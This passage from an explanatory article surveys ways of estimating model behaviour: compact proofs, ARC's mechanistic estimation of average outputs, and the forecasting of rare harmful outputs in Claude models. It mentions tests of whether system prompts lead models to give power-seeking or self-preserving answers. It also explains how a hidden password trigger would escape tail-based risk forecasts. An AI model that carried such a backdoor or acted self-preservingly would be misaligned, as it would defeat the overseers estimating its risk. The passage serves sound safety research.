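This knowledge reduces the checking needed. For the input 5, 40, 12, 8, the researchers proved, roughly, that the model must be right if it is right on every simpler input with the same maximum (40), the same last number (8) and at most one of the other values (5 or 12). There are far fewer of these simpler inputs, and one check covers many of the originals. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so all sufficiently small numbers can share one check.

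| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of leftover terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything they leave unexplained. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer ahead by 5 points on some inputs and by 2 on others, and the unexplained parts could shift the gap by up to 3. The researchers can then prove the model correct only on the first group, even if it gets both right.

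The guarantee can therefore be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length that treated attention as depending only on a number's size, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention came closer to working that way.

Worst-case error bounds also grow quickly. Treating attention this way introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the weight matrices behind it separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors don't combine that way in practice, but there may be no short explanation of why they don't. A model with dozens of layers would have many more such errors.

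*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs, and recommends such proofs for judging how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is, however researchers found it. Gross and colleagues proposed a different approach, replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases.

### Estimating averages without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop such estimates. It wants to calculate a model's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

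ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, turns this into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Running a model *M* on 1/*ε*² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of *ε*² × Var[*M*(*x*)]. The conjecture is that, for any type of model, some algorithm can match this error in about the same time by using an explanation of the model's structure. The explanation must be no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. To prevent the answer from being stored in the explanation, the algorithm has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the model.

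The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but ARC researcher Mike Winer describes it as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a model takes *n*-bit inputs, a rough calculation from its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs we test. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results change only what we know about those 100 inputs. To estimate 1, the algorithm would need an explanation of why the model always outputs 1.

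This is a much stricter standard than most interpretability research uses. It also places less emphasis on human understanding, since ARC expects the explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly as hard to read. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that was competitive with sampling on a geometric problem (the size of the region where several random half-spaces overlap) and had made progress on networks with one trained layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives methods for the geometric problem and related ones, such as random logic formulas. The most important result for neural networks came in May 2026 from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*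 (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

One can find an average without running the network. For example, two neurons might each have an input that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer weights their outputs by 2 and −1 and adds them, its average input is 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40.

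To continue past that neuron, we also need the variance of its input, which depends on how the first two neurons vary together. That input is also no longer exactly normally distributed. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, then variances and covariances. The later ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm updates all cumulants up to some order *K*, layer by layer, until it reaches the output.

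For a network with *n* neurons per layer, reaching a squared error of about *ε*² takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² with sampling and *n*/*ε*² with the best version of the algorithm. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and requires *ε*² to be at most about 1/*n*². In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, where both methods used the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. The algorithm often took longer to run, because its code was unoptimised. For networks with eight hidden layers, the version with *K* = 4 did worse than sampling.

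Depth proved a serious problem for ARC's algorithm. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on the algorithm by any method. The first main round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's method with *K* = 3 fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

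The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ. The switch made depth/width 8 times smaller, which for *K* = 3 would make this limit 512 times smaller. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported being in about tenth place in the new round with a version of ARC's method.

These results show that a calculation from the weights can beat sampling. But random networks haven't learned anything, so the algorithm has not yet been tested on a learned mechanism like the one for addition. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants may become important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones. ARC hopes to extract this information during training, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand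 even one non-trivial problem of this type.

Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for what people ask chatbots. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as we understand the model mechanistically, because training optimises the model to look good to us and nothing optimises the inputs that way.

### Rare behaviours

ARC wants to beat sampling mainly so that it can estimate the probability of rare but catastrophic behaviour. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, we will almost certainly see no cases in 1,000 random samples and estimate its probability as zero. But it would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

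Understanding a model's structure could make the probability of rare behaviour much easier to estimate. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

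Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Their algorithm did better than sampling and three other methods for probabilities down to nearly one in 50 million.

For language models, the evidence is less favourable to methods based on internals. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of estimating such probabilities in small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for the bias this introduces. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates. Both beat ordinary sampling, but the search method did better.

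In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate without looking inside the model. A model's outputs are partly random, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on another try. The elicitation probability *p* of a query is the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour being studied. Even if a thousand queries all produce safe answers, their elicitation probabilities can differ, and the highest ones indicate how close the model is to failing.

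The method converts each probability to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries with a score above *ψ*. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores approximately follow a straight line,

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is then

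*ψ*ₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Then −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for one query in 10,000. Repeating the step gives 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%, for one in 100,000.

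The new method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

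Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but usually tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of information. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. The method also predicted fairly well whether some system prompt would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

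The individual probabilities don't have to be high for the overall risk to be. The chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is about 63%.

The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The first is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is doubtful when people adapt their jailbreaks to the model. The second is that the test queries already show the shape of the tail, so that the rarest failures look like more extreme versions of the near-misses. A hidden trigger would violate the second assumption. If one query in a million contained a password that always made the model misbehave, and the model was safe on all the others, the ten highest scores from 1,000 test queries would show no trace of the problem. ARC wants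 to avoid this kind of inference from seen to unseen behaviour, but its methods can't yet analyse a model with such a trigger.

### Guarantees and model size

| Approach | What it predicts | Guarantee | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns (Li and colleagues) | which rule a model follows on unfamiliar inputs | none; a correlation across similar models | small transformers trained on artificial tasks |
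| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | a minimum average accuracy | certain, for the stated distribution | one-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters |
| Mechanistic estimation (Wu and colleagues) | the average output | a proven limit on the error, averaged over random weights, if the network is wide enough | untrained networks with about 330,000 parameters in the main test |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | the highest probability of a behaviour among many queries | none; depends on the shape of the tail | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other commercial models |

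Only one approach here works on commercial language models, and it doesn't explain them. It connects individual queries to a distribution through their probabilities, so developers can use it to learn that a failure is likely, but not what causes it. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a statement about every input, but so far only for models that researchers could have checked exhaustively anyway.

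Researchers could test attribution graphs this way without any new theory. They could build an explanation from the graphs for some prompts, write down what it implies for a new random sample, and check those predictions against the model's answers. They could then compare the predictions' accuracy with that of a simple guess. Sums that a model gets wrong would be a good place to start, because guessing that the model adds correctly always fails on them.
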